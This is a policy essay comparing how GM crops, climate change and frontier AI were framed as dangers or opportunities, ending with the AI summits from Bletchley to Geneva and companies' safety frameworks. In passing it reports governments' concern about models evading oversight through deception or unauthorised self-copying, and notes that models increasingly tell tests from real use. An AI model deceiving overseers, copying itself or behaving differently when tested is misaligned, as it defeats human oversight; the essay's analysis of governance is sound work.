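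The law matters most in explaining the transatlantic split, which an article in the biotechnology trade magazine GEN (2005) traced to the different ways governments had framed the risks in the 1980s. Europe's Directive 90/220 required a separate public decision on each modified crop, and national governments took part, so a minister facing angry voters could vote against a crop. The American Framework required no such decision. American opponents of nuclear power had won at Calvert Cliffs because a court could enforce a new environmental statute. The Framework's designers avoided creating another statute of that kind, so the many American courts, committees and agencies were of little use to Bohlen in 2000.

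The StarLink scandal embarrassed a company, and newspapers assigned the story mostly to business and science reporters, whereas the BSE scandal discredited the scientific advisers whose judgment the whole approval system depended on.

Tiberghien and Papic, writing about 2004 to 2006, called the EU's rules on assessment, tracing and labelling the most rigorous in the world, but still found the policy unstable and weak in legitimacy. European speeches also revealed little about European rules. According to Levidow (2009), in *Making Europe Unsafe for Agbiotech*, biotechnology stood for European progress from the 1980s onwards, then for the "knowledge-based society", and finally for the Lisbon agenda, the growth programme of 2000. European leaders launched that programme in the middle of the five years in which their governments refused to approve any new modified crops.

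## Climate change: what happened when a danger was presented as an economic opportunity

Genetic engineering dropped down the American agenda partly because the hazard came to look smaller. Climate change is a better case for seeing the effect of reframing alone, because the evidence of harm grew stronger over the decades in which politicians reframed it. Republicans in the United States adopted a milder name for the danger in 2002. A few years later the British government began to present cutting emissions as a way to grow the economy, and then took climate change to the UN Security Council.

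### How climate change reached Congress

Congress held only two hearings on climate change between 1969 and 1984. It held three in 1987, eight in 1988 and 21 in 1989, then settled at about eight a year until 2006. In *Utilization of Science-Based Information on Climate Change in Decision Making*, Vedlitz, Lindquist and colleagues (2010) found these hearings, 168 in all, by searching the records for "climate change", "global warming" and "greenhouse gas". Newspaper coverage also jumped in 1988 and stayed fairly high.

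The same team, Liu, Lindquist and Vedlitz (2011), tried to explain the series statistically in *Explaining Media and Congressional Attention to Global Climate Change, 1969-2005*. They used vector autoregression, which predicts each series from its own past and the past of the others, so press coverage can influence hearings and vice versa. They also included atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration, an index of extreme weather in the United States, high-profile international events and the output of climate science. All of these generally raised attention, though their effects on the press and Congress differed. The study is good evidence that attention to a slow danger can grow without a single focusing event. However, it covers only 37 years, which is short for a model with so many variables, and it measures how much attention the subject received regardless of how it was framed.

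Vedlitz and colleagues separately analysed how 608 articles from four American newspapers framed climate change. They recorded whether each article called it harmful, which other subjects it brought in, and whether it proposed a solution. The odds of proposing a solution were 3.2 times as high in articles that linked climate change to energy and 2.2 times as high in those that linked it to the economy, but about half as high in those that treated it as a matter for scientific research. An article with an even chance of proposing a solution would thus have a 76 per cent chance if it discussed energy and a 32 per cent chance if it discussed research. The energy result is partly to be expected, since most solutions to climate change involve changes in energy. Articles that called climate change harmful also proposed solutions more often, with each step from "not harmful" through "mixed" to "harmful"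 multiplying the odds by 4.3. Describing the danger evidently did not keep writers from proposing a remedy in the same article.

Climate change was not a partisan issue at first. *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, by AI Impacts, a research group on the future of AI, notes that Margaret Thatcher was the first head of government to raise the issue at the UN, in 1989. The US Senate approved the 1992 UN climate convention without a roll-call vote. The US parties later divided over climate change, which affected what Congress paid attention to. In a study summarised by the Institute for Science, Technology and Public Policy (2015), Liu, Vedlitz and Park found that Congresses under Democratic control tended to seek out scientific evidence of warming and to advance energy regulation.

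### A less frightening name

In 2002, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz wrote a memo on how his party should talk about the environment, which he thought was probably its weakest subject. He advised Republicans to say "climate change" instead of "global warming". One focus group member had told him that "climate change" sounded like going from Pittsburgh to Fort Lauderdale, and he thought it suggested something people could control, while "global warming" had "catastrophic connotations".

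Luntz's advice on vocabulary mattered less than his advice that Republicans make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue. The Sightline Institute, an environmental research group, quotes that passage. *Marketing climate change policies* (2009), a post on the law professors' blog Legal Planet, objects most to the advice about certainty, because Luntz acknowledged in the same memo that the scientific debate was closing. The newspaper evidence suggests that this advice was shrewd, because articles that presented climate change as a research question were less likely than others to propose action.

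Luntz warned his readers against a simple appeal to business. He wrote that voters would choose environmental protection over deregulation every time, and that talk of economic cost impressed the Chamber of Commerce more than it did ordinary people. He preferred to say that American inventors would solve the problem better than a treaty could, which allowed politicians to play down the danger and praise innovation in the same speech.

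President Bush used "global warming" often in his 2001 speeches and almost never in 2002, according to a press report that the campaign group CorpWatch reposted. But in March 2001 he had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding emission limits for rich countries, so the change in wording cannot have caused that decision. For the rest of his presidency, the administration paid for research on technologies such as hydrogen cars, backed measures that also saved money or reduced air pollution, and required no major cuts in emissions. It would have had reason to do this whatever words it used. Congress went on holding hearings. The milder language may have made inaction easier to defend, but that is a much smaller effect than changing the policy.

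Schuldt and colleagues asked some Americans whether "global warming" was happening and others whether "climate change" was. Among Republicans, 44 per cent agreed that global warming was happening and 60 per cent agreed that climate change was. The wording made no difference among Democrats. Luntz chose "climate change" because it was less alarming, but the term made his own party's voters more willing to agree that the problem existed.

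### Cutting emissions as a growth strategy

The Stern Review, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British Treasury in 2006, described climate change in terms finance ministries use. Stern estimated that unchecked warming would cost the equivalent of at least 5 per cent of world output a year, and that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1 per cent. The launch summary went further and called action "the pro-growth strategy", with markets for low-carbon technology worth at least $500 billion by 2050.

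Britain then passed the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set a binding target of cutting emissions by 80 per cent by 2050, with legal budgets every five years and an independent committee to check progress. Presenting climate change as an opportunity did not push the danger off the British agenda. Whether it produced the Act is less clear, because campaigners had been pressing for such a law since 2005. Stern's argument probably helped with the Treasury, which might otherwise have resisted.

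Seven governments, including Britain's, commissioned a sequel from a group of former heads of government, finance ministers and business leaders, with Stern as co-chair. *Better Growth, Better Climate* (Global Commission on the Economy and Climate, 2014) estimated that the world would spend about $90 trillion on infrastructure over the next 15 years anyway, and that building it in low-carbon form would add only about $270 billion a year, which lower fuel bills might repay. At the launch, the former Mexican president Felipe Calderón called the choice between growth and climate "a false dilemma" (UNEP, 2014).

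The commission kept the unpopular measures. Its ten recommendations include a strong carbon price, an end to fossil fuel subsidies (then about $600 billion a year, against $100 billion for clean energy) and a lasting international agreement. It acknowledged that measures that paid for themselves could deliver only part of the emission cuts needed by 2030, at least half and perhaps 90 per cent if everything went well. Some of the remaining measures, such as capturing carbon and storing it underground, would have net costs that countries would bear solely to reduce climate risk, so the promise of economic opportunity gives a finance minister no reason to fund them.

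None of the ten recommendations is primarily about adaptation, meaning protection against the warming that emission cuts will not prevent. A sea wall prevents losses but earns no revenue, and no country expects to build a leading export industry from sea walls. Adaptation has remained poorly funded, receiving about 5 per cent of the world's climate finance in 2021 and 2022, according to the Climate Policy Initiative. The opportunity framing doesn't fully explain the low figure, because private investors would avoid sea walls however they were described, and adaptation spending is difficult to count.

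The United States in 2009 shows more clearly which policies benefit from this framing. In February Congress passed a stimulus law with about $90 billion for clean energy. The same Congress then considered a cap-and-trade bill, which would have set a falling limit on emissions and let companies trade permits under it. Its supporters did what advocates of reframing recommend. Guber (2020), in *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment*, describes a coalition called Clean Energy Works, which included Ford, British Petroleum and the car workers' union and talked about energy and jobs. Luntz changed sides and told climate campaigners to go further in that direction. According to Mother Jones' *The First Rule of Fighting Climate Change*, he reported that both Democrats and Republicans ranked climate as the least important reason to support cap-and-trade. The bill passed the House narrowly in June 2009,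 and Senate leaders abandoned it a year later.

A deep recession and the Senate's 60-vote threshold would have hurt any such bill, so its failure is weak evidence about the opportunity frame. The contrast with the stimulus is stronger evidence. The same Congress and president considered both measures, and supporters made the same jobs argument for both, but the one that handed out money passed and the one that imposed a limit failed. Public preferences followed the same pattern before either vote. In the 2007 national survey by Vedlitz and colleagues, 97 per cent of respondents wanted to develop renewable energy, while 40 per cent would accept more expensive fossil fuels. Only about 7 per cent of the people approached took part, so the gap is more reliable than the exact figures. The opportunity frame did not create this preference, but it gave politicians a respectable way to follow it by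 presenting the subsidy as the climate policy.

The United States took the same approach in 2022, when the Inflation Reduction Act offered hundreds of billions of dollars in tax credits for clean energy and manufacturing but set no national limit on emissions. Its supporters expected that factories in Republican districts would protect the credits from a change of government. In July 2025, a Republican Congress ended many of them early. Britain's legal limit on emissions has outlasted several changes of government, although politicians now dispute it more than they used to. Two laws are too few to establish a rule, but these two don't support the hope that benefits to industry protect a policy better than a legal duty does.

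Binding limits may also help to sustain media attention to a subject. Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media attention for climate change around the world*, compared newspapers in 27 countries from 1996 to 2010 and found coverage particularly high in countries with tough emission targets under the Kyoto Protocol. The comparison can't show whether the targets increased coverage, because countries that already cared about the climate were more likely to accept tough targets.

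### Where the opportunity lies in climate policy and in AI

In climate policy, most of the economic opportunity comes from solving the problem. Even if a government subsidises a wind farm only for the jobs, the wind farm still displaces some coal. With AI, the opportunity comes from the technology that creates the frontier risks, so subsidising data centres for the jobs produces more capable models sooner, and the government has to deal with their dangers separately. The nearest climate equivalent of an AI opportunity agenda is the case for more oil and coal, which also promises growth and national strength.

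The growth of wind and solar power under an opportunity frame is therefore no reason to expect that promoting AI will reduce frontier risks as a by-product. Promoting AI and reducing risk do overlap to some extent, since companies sell testing and security tools and customers pay for models that behave reliably. But the measures that matter most for severe harms, such as holding back a model until someone has tested it properly, look more like carbon storage, because they cost money and somebody has to want the reduction in risk for its own sake.

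In climate policy, the business opportunity and the remedy were largely the same thing, yet governments funded the profitable parts of the remedy far more readily than the unprofitable ones. This pattern will probably be stronger in AI safety, which has fewer profitable parts, so presenting AI as an opportunity should leave more safety work without a sponsor. But safety rules for AI could be easier to pass than emission limits, if somebody puts them on the agenda. A carbon limit raises costs for everyone who drives or heats a house, whereas a rule on frontier models falls on a handful of rich companies and most voters would never notice it.

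### A new venue without authority

In April 2007, six months after the Stern Review, Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council to call the Council's first debate on climate change. The foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the debate. AP's *Security Council tackles climate change* (2007) reported that she called action on climate change a "security imperative" because a changing climate could ignite conflicts. More than 50 delegations spoke, according to the United Nations press office.

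In the terms of agenda-setting theory, Britain was venue shopping. Climate negotiations under the 1992 convention required agreement among nearly all countries, whereas the Security Council has 15 members and can make decisions that bind everyone. The countries that would have lost influence recognised this at once. Mail & Guardian's *Security Council meeting on climate challenged* (2007) reports that Pakistan, speaking for China and the 130 developing countries of the Group of 77, said the Council had "no role" on climate change and that the convention was the proper forum. The Non-Aligned Movement, with 117 members, complained of encroachment on the General Assembly. Many of these governments were seriously concerned about warming but objected to the venue. They saw climate change as a development issue, which included the question of who should pay.

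Britain's ambassador said beforehand that he planned neither a resolution nor a formal statement, the news agency IPS reported. The Security Council's debate in July 2018 was its first on climate and security in seven years, and IISD's *UN Security Council addresses climate change as a security risk* (2018) found that members still disagreed about whether the Council should discuss the subject. According to a chair's summary from the UN Security Council (2020), the Council had held five such debates in 13 years by July 2020. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate risk a regular part of the Council's work on conflicts.

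Below that level, the UN did do more to analyse how drought and floods feed conflicts, and it gained a few staff to do so. UN News' *Climate change recognized as ‘threat multiplier’* lists the steps since 2007, among them a 2017 resolution acknowledging that climate contributes to instability in the Lake Chad region. In 2018 UN agencies set up a small joint team on climate and security. But emission limits stayed with the climate convention, where the 2015 Paris Agreement let each country choose its own target. Even an enthusiastic Council would have struggled to change that, because a security frame directs attention to the consequences of warming, and the bodies that handle wars and refugees have no authority over power stations.

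The Calvert Cliffs case turned out differently because the court could order the Atomic Energy Commission to act. The Security Council can also issue orders, but five of its members hold vetoes, and two of them, China and Russia, did not want it to take up climate change.

### Survey experiments on reframing

Many supporters of climate policy hoped that better framing would win over the public. Nisbet (2009), in *Communicating Climate Change*, argued that a popular new American president would not be enough, and that the public needed reasons to care that fitted its existing values. Bain and colleagues (2012) provided some experimental support for this idea, reporting that people who denied climate change were more willing to act when they read that action would make society more considerate or advance the economy and technology.

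*Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (Bernauer and McGrath, 2016) reports two experiments on 1,664 Americans. Each participant read a randomly assigned text that justified climate policy by one benefit: lower climate risk, economic gains, stronger communities or better health. Participants then answered questions about their support for government policy, their intentions to change their own behaviour and their willingness to act as environmental citizens. The differences between the groups were tiny and formed no consistent pattern. Sceptics were no easier to persuade. In the first experiment, they seemed to support policy less after reading the texts about benefits other than lower climate risk, though the difference could be chance.

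The study deliberately followed parts of the design used by Bain's team, so its result was close to a failed replication. The paper acknowledges that other wordings, pictures or samples might give a different result. It attributes the finding to people being "pre-treated", meaning they have already heard so many competing claims about climate change that one more paragraph makes no difference. If so, frames should work better on a subject that people know little about.

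McCright and colleagues (2016) tested positive frames, including economic opportunity and national security, alongside a message denying climate change. The positive frames had little or no effect on what people believed, while the denial message reduced belief in climate change and support for cutting emissions, especially among conservatives. Later experiments on policies to reduce meat eating and the use of fossil-fuelled cars also found that framing alone was unlikely to change entrenched attitudes or build support.

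Some studies did find that framing affects support for climate policy. Severson and Coleman found that appeals to scientific evidence and to economic fairness raised support, although an appeal to economic efficiency did not. In a 2015 survey across 24 countries, Bain's team reported that people who expected side benefits from climate action were more willing to act, but this was a correlation, and people who like a policy tend to expect good things of it. Overall, some frames slightly change some people's views, and the economic frame has a poor record. Bernauer and McGrath advised governments to keep climate risk as the main justification, because money and public attention are limited and working on other arguments might weaken the case that scientists had spent decades building.

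### Why officials can respond when the public does not

Experiments of this kind measure whether people approve of a policy, while hearings measure what legislators spend time on, and the two can move in opposite directions. *Time to Wake Up* (Guber, Bohr and Dunlap, 2021) covers 2,727 climate speeches made in Congress between 1996 and 2015. The speeches peaked during the cap-and-trade fight of 2009, when Republicans spoke about climate unusually often in order to attack the bill. *Stories of Climate Change* (Mayer, 2012) reports that the share of political independents who thought the earth was warming fell from 75 to 53 per cent at about the time Congress was giving the subject more attention than ever.

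Officials also respond to a new frame because it can make an issue part of their job, which it does not do for voters. Once the Stern Review had presented climate change as a question of growth and investment, Treasury economists had work to do on it even if they cared no more about the climate than before, and a finance minister who ignored it could lose out to other departments. A new frame can therefore reorganise work inside a government through a few dozen people, even if public opinion does not change.

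The best direct evidence on how officials respond to fear and hope comes from *Presidential stories of fear* (Peterson and Zanocco, 2024), which sorted American presidents' statements on climate change into plain statements, "stories of fear" about problems and victims, and "stories of hope" about solutions, and compared them over time with congressional hearings. Plain statements had no relationship with hearings, but stories did, and stories of fear had larger effects than stories of hope. Those patterns appeared only when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, perhaps because committee chairs hold hearings to help a president of their own party. But a president may also tell such stories when he knows that his allies are already planning hearings, so the stories may not be what causes them.

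If the result holds, a president who talks about the opportunities in climate policy loses some of Congress's attention without winning over the public. Public opinion matters more when a policy has a visible cost. Legislators can hold a hearing or pass a subsidy without asking much of voters, but the 2009 cap-and-trade bill would have raised energy prices during a recession, and senators who had sat through years of hearings on the dangers of climate change would not vote for it.

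## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva, 2023 to 2027

Frontier AI has its own series of international summits, whereas governments that wanted to treat climate change as a security threat had to raise it in the UN Security Council, which was created to deal with wars. In November 2023 the British government invited other governments and the leading AI companies to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most capable models. South Korea, France and India have hosted later summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in June 2027.

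The summits have no founding treaty and no permanent staff, budget or membership. Each host chooses the title, agenda and guest list, and leads the drafting of the text that governments sign. A host can therefore change the subject on its own, whereas opponents of nuclear power needed a court, several states and about twenty years to do so.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The AI Safety Summit had a narrow aim. The UK government convened it to identify the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). New Zealand joined a year later.

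The Bletchley Declaration opens with two paragraphs on what AI could do for health, education, food and the climate. It then turns to "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. The signatories named deliberate misuse and loss of control as the main worries, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and accepted that the harm could be "serious, even catastrophic". They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to write risk-based national policies, which could differ from country to country. They encouraged companies to be open about how they planned to measure and control dangerous capabilities, but required nothing of them.

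Most of the practical results came outside the declaration. On the second day, ten of the governments and the EU, without China, met companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement that governments and developers should work together on testing. The government also told members of Parliament that it had encouraged companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, launched an AI Safety Institute and commissioned a report on the state of the science from Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning.

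### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit and called it the AI Seoul Summit, dropping "Safety" from the name. The UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park* announced that it would also cover innovation and the fair sharing of benefits. Even so, governments and companies made more definite promises about frontier models in Seoul than at any other summit in the series.

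*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces the three texts that governments agreed. Leaders of the ten countries and the EU that had met the companies at Bletchley gathered online on 21 May and signed a short declaration and an annex on cooperation in safety science. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. China signed none of the three.

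The ministers were more specific than their leaders had been at Bletchley. They described models that might help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also planned to agree on risk thresholds, which are limits set in advance beyond which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. One example is a level of skill at helping novices make a pathogen. They said they would work on these thresholds with companies and researchers, and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, the British minister responsible, called this "phase two of the AI safety agenda", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*.

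The most far-reaching commitments at the Seoul summit came from companies. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Besides the big American developers, they included Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in the AI policy collection AGORA, each company undertook to assess the severe risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, explain how it would keep models below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the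 company would not develop or deploy the model. Each company was to publish all this in a safety framework by the French summit.

The commitments named a product and a date, so anyone could check whether a company had kept its word. By the standard used for the other cases, they count as attention in rules, even though no one would inspect the companies or fine them.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its summit on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and invited a much larger group, with participants from over 100 countries. The final statement, in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has 60 signatories, including China, India, the EU and the African Union Commission. Its six priorities include wider access to AI, a thriving AI industry without too much market concentration, jobs, environmental sustainability and international governance. Safety is one of seven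 qualities in the second priority, which is AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy".

The founding members of a new public interest AI platform promised to support shared data, open models and technical help for poorer countries. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and agreed to form a network of observatories to study its effects on work. They made no new promises about frontier models. They commended the earlier summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments that companies had made there, which were due at this summit. The only risk they said they would keep addressing was to the integrity of information.

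The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris declaration. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, had argued in his speech there for opportunity over safety. British officials objected instead that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security, so Britain's refusal does not show that it opposed the safety agenda.

### New Delhi, February 2026, and the plans for Geneva

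India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the first in the series held in the Global South. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) describes a shift since Bletchley from the existential risks of frontier systems to the real-world impact of AI. The agenda had seven pillars, called chakras, including skills, science, energy efficiency, access to AI resources and economic growth. Only the pillar on trustworthy AI was obviously connected with safety. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, put the resulting boost at $200 billion.

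*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the UN's agricultural development fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Cuba all endorsed the declaration. Of the 28 countries that had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye are on the Delhi list.

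As several commentators have noted, the declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". It does not contain "safe" either. The passage closest to these subjects is a short section on secure and trusted AI, in which the endorsers recognised the importance of security in AI systems and of voluntary measures led by industry.

India did obtain promises from companies, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Companies agreed to publish anonymised and aggregated findings on how people use AI, to help governments judge its effect on jobs and productivity. They also agreed to improve testing in different languages and cultural settings. Under the frontier commitments made at Seoul, by contrast, companies agreed to say when a model would be too dangerous to release. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) and IANS's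 *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* both cover the summit's results, and the IANS article lists Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen among the participants, alongside global firms.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, sixteen months after Delhi, the longest gap so far. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities, seizing the opportunities of AI and fostering its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the programme, and it plans preparatory events with governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. The word "safe" has returned, but the Swiss apply it to the use of AI, whereas the worry at Bletchley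 was mostly about what developers were building. The Swiss office also says it has left the framework open to new developments, so the summit could still take up frontier risks.

### Counting words in the declarations

The change in language is large enough to show up in a rough word count. The table shows how often five words appear per 1,000 words of each declaration. "Risk", for example, appears 18 times in the 1,135 words agreed at Bletchley, or 15.9 times per 1,000. The count includes plurals and compounds such as "risk-based" but excludes headings, the leaders' annex and the lists of signatories. The last column gives the number of dated commitments on frontier models, meaning specific work that governments said they would have ready by a particular time.

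| Declaration | Words | Risk | Safety | Security | Innovation | Opportunity | Dated commitments on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 15.9 | 10.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | 682 | 5.9 | 11.7 | 0 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | 1,771 | 12.4 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
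| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0 |

The word "risk" almost vanished from the summit texts between Seoul and Paris, and "safety" fell by more than half and then to zero. But "opportunity" was more common at Bletchley than at Paris or Delhi, and "innovation" rose at Seoul and has gradually declined since. Diplomats seem to have removed language about danger without adding more about benefits, at least in those words. The Delhi text uses "adoption" six times, compared with none at Bletchley, and "voluntary" ten times.

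These counts are very small. One more "risk" in the Paris statement would have doubled its rate, so only the large differences are meaningful. The counts also include every use of a word, whatever its context. The one "security" at Bletchley is food security. The six in the Seoul ministers' statement include the UN Security Council and energy security, and one use of "safety" there is in "social safety nets". Of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement, two refer to the earlier summits, one is an item in a list of themes for global reflection, and one is half of the phrase "Trust and Safety". Once context is considered, the drop between Seoul and Paris is steeper than the table shows.

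Synonyms cause the opposite error. A count of "safety" misses words like "robust" and "trustworthy", which appear in the Delhi text and which an official could use to raise the dangers of AI models without upsetting anyone. "Frontier" is a better marker, because diplomats have few other words for the most capable models. It appears eight times in the Bletchley text, twice in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 13 times in the Seoul ministers' statement and never in the Paris and Delhi texts.

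The worst problem is that the amount of talk about risk does not track the number of commitments. Governments talked about risk most at Bletchley but set themselves no deadline there. The only dated item in any of these texts is the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds, which was itself only an "ambition". A looser rule that also counts definite but undated undertakings adds one at Bletchley (supporting a network of safety research), one for the Seoul leaders (building networks between safety institutes) and two for the ministers (sharing tests and writing testing guidelines). Paris and Delhi still score zero. The drop after Seoul therefore appears under either rule, but the ranking of Bletchley against Seoul depends on which rule is used. The table also leaves out the companies' own commitments, the strongest result of the series, because they are in a separate document and the table counts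 only declarations.

### The report that governments kept

The evidence report commissioned at Bletchley has continued through three changes to the summits' title. Bengio's team published an interim version for the Seoul summit and the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), just before the Paris summit. Bengio led 96 experts on that edition, with a panel of advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The second edition came out in February 2026, in time for the Delhi summit. The British government's AI institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, have provided staff for both editions.

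The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope as the summits broadened theirs. The 2025 edition had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) dropped these subjects and concentrated on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, though it still covered jobs and human autonomy. It appeared in the same month that the word "risk" disappeared from the leaders' text. One reason for the narrower scope was that a new UN scientific panel, which Bengio also co-chairs, would look at the wider effects. The panel released its preliminary findings in July 2026 (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

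In a foreword to the 2026 edition of the safety report, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister for electronics and information technology, wrote that safety and security "remain critical priorities" and that India had a key role in shaping global AI safety efforts. His government was then hosting a summit whose declaration did not mention safety. He was probably sincere in both cases. The declaration had to be acceptable to 89 parties, whereas he could mention safety in the foreword without needing their agreement.

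The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, and governments do not have to act on it. The report is evidence that an institution kept paying attention to frontier risks, but it is little evidence of whether ministers act on what they read. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, had a Commerce Department official on the 2025 advisory panel but is not in the published list of countries for 2026.

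### The frameworks and the missing thresholds

Companies' safety frameworks also survived, though less completely. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025 four more companies had joined the original sixteen, and twelve companies had published a framework, including ten of the original group. The other six (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi) were not on METR's list, ten months after the deadline.

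The Seoul summit can account for at most seven of the ten frameworks, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before it. The deadline seems to have prompted some of the seven, since Meta and Microsoft released theirs in the week before the Paris summit opened. The six companies that had not published frameworks faced no visible consequences. The Paris signatories did not mention them, and neither did the Delhi declaration.

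The frameworks vary in quality. All sixteen original companies had promised to stop development in the extreme case, but METR found conditions for doing so in eight published frameworks, six of them from the original sixteen. Cohere concentrated on malware and discriminatory outputs, which are real problems but not the catastrophes the governments had in mind at Seoul.

In February 2026, three days after the Delhi summit ended, one of those six, Anthropic, rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version no longer implies that the company will pause if it cannot keep risks acceptable (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave several reasons. One company could not achieve some of the safeguards alone. Test results were ambiguous, because its models passed quick checks for dangerous biological knowledge but slower laboratory trials were inconclusive. The policy climate had also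 "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", so governments were unlikely to impose the same duties on its rivals.

This is about the most direct testimony available that an opportunity frame in government weakened a frontier commitment, but it deserves some suspicion because a company that wants to keep up with competitors has good reason to blame the political climate. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the old pledge already had an escape clause in case competitors did not match it. They disliked the change at first because it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker pledge without the extra openness that came with it. On balance they preferred an honest statement to a promise that the company would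 have broken. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular public reports on risk. Williams and Freund also note that company frameworks became the basis for legal duties in California, New York and the EU, so Anthropic cannot rewrite the part of the Seoul bargain that is now law.

The governments' plan for common thresholds lapsed. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not explain what became of the proposals. Each company has instead set its own, and these are difficult to compare. In the excerpts that METR collected, OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Microsoft grades the help on a four-step scale according to the skill of the person who receives it. A model could cross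 one company's threshold but not another's, and no public body could say which company's threshold was right.

Neglect could explain the lapse, but so could the difficulty of setting thresholds. Anthropic could not tell whether its own model had crossed one, even with full access to it, and ministers from 27 countries would have struggled to agree on where to set one. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a well-placed threshold might fail to catch a dangerous model. Still, the difficulty is a poor reason for silence, because governments could have told the public in Paris that the work was harder than expected and set a new date.

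Who was responsible for each commitment may explain most of the pattern. The evidence report had a chair and a paid secretariat. The frameworks had the support of companies that wanted to look responsible and, later, of legislators who turned them into law. Nobody in particular was responsible for the thresholds. With three cases this is only a guess, but it fits the fact that the summits have no staff of their own, so each new host inherits the last one's promises without anyone whose job is to keep them.

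### The case for a broader agenda

Many people who work on frontier risks describe the history of the summits as a decline, but supporters of the wider agenda have good answers to that criticism.

Supporters of the broader agenda can point first to the rise in African participation, from three signatories at Bletchley to twelve endorsements at Delhi. Only governments with leading AI companies can do much about how those companies train models, so most others can do little more than listen to a discussion of frontier safety. Bengio and colleagues reported that over half the population used AI in some countries, while the share was probably below 10 per cent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments of countries with low use can act on access, skills and electricity, and they would have had little reason to attend summits that ignored those subjects. A future agreement on dangerous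 models will need their support to keep developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images. Bengio and colleagues describe these harms as well documented, whereas some of the worst frontier scenarios remain uncertain. Someone who has lost her savings to a cloned voice could fairly ask why leaders spent their first summit on hypothetical catastrophes. Later hosts were taking up subjects that the Bletchley signatories had acknowledged and then set aside, including bias, privacy and the digital divide.

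Supporters can also argue that inclusion is part of safety. A model's refusals may be weaker in languages its developer hardly tested, and the Delhi commitment on multilingual testing would help find such gaps. Vaishnaw made a similar point when he tied AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and to institutions that are ready for the technology.

The last argument comes from agenda theory. Leaders can attend to very few subjects, and specialists handle the rest, often well. If an expert report, several national institutes and a set of company frameworks cover frontier risks, governments have not abandoned those risks when a summit turns to other subjects. The change of subject may even have protected the specialists' work from ministers' quarrels.

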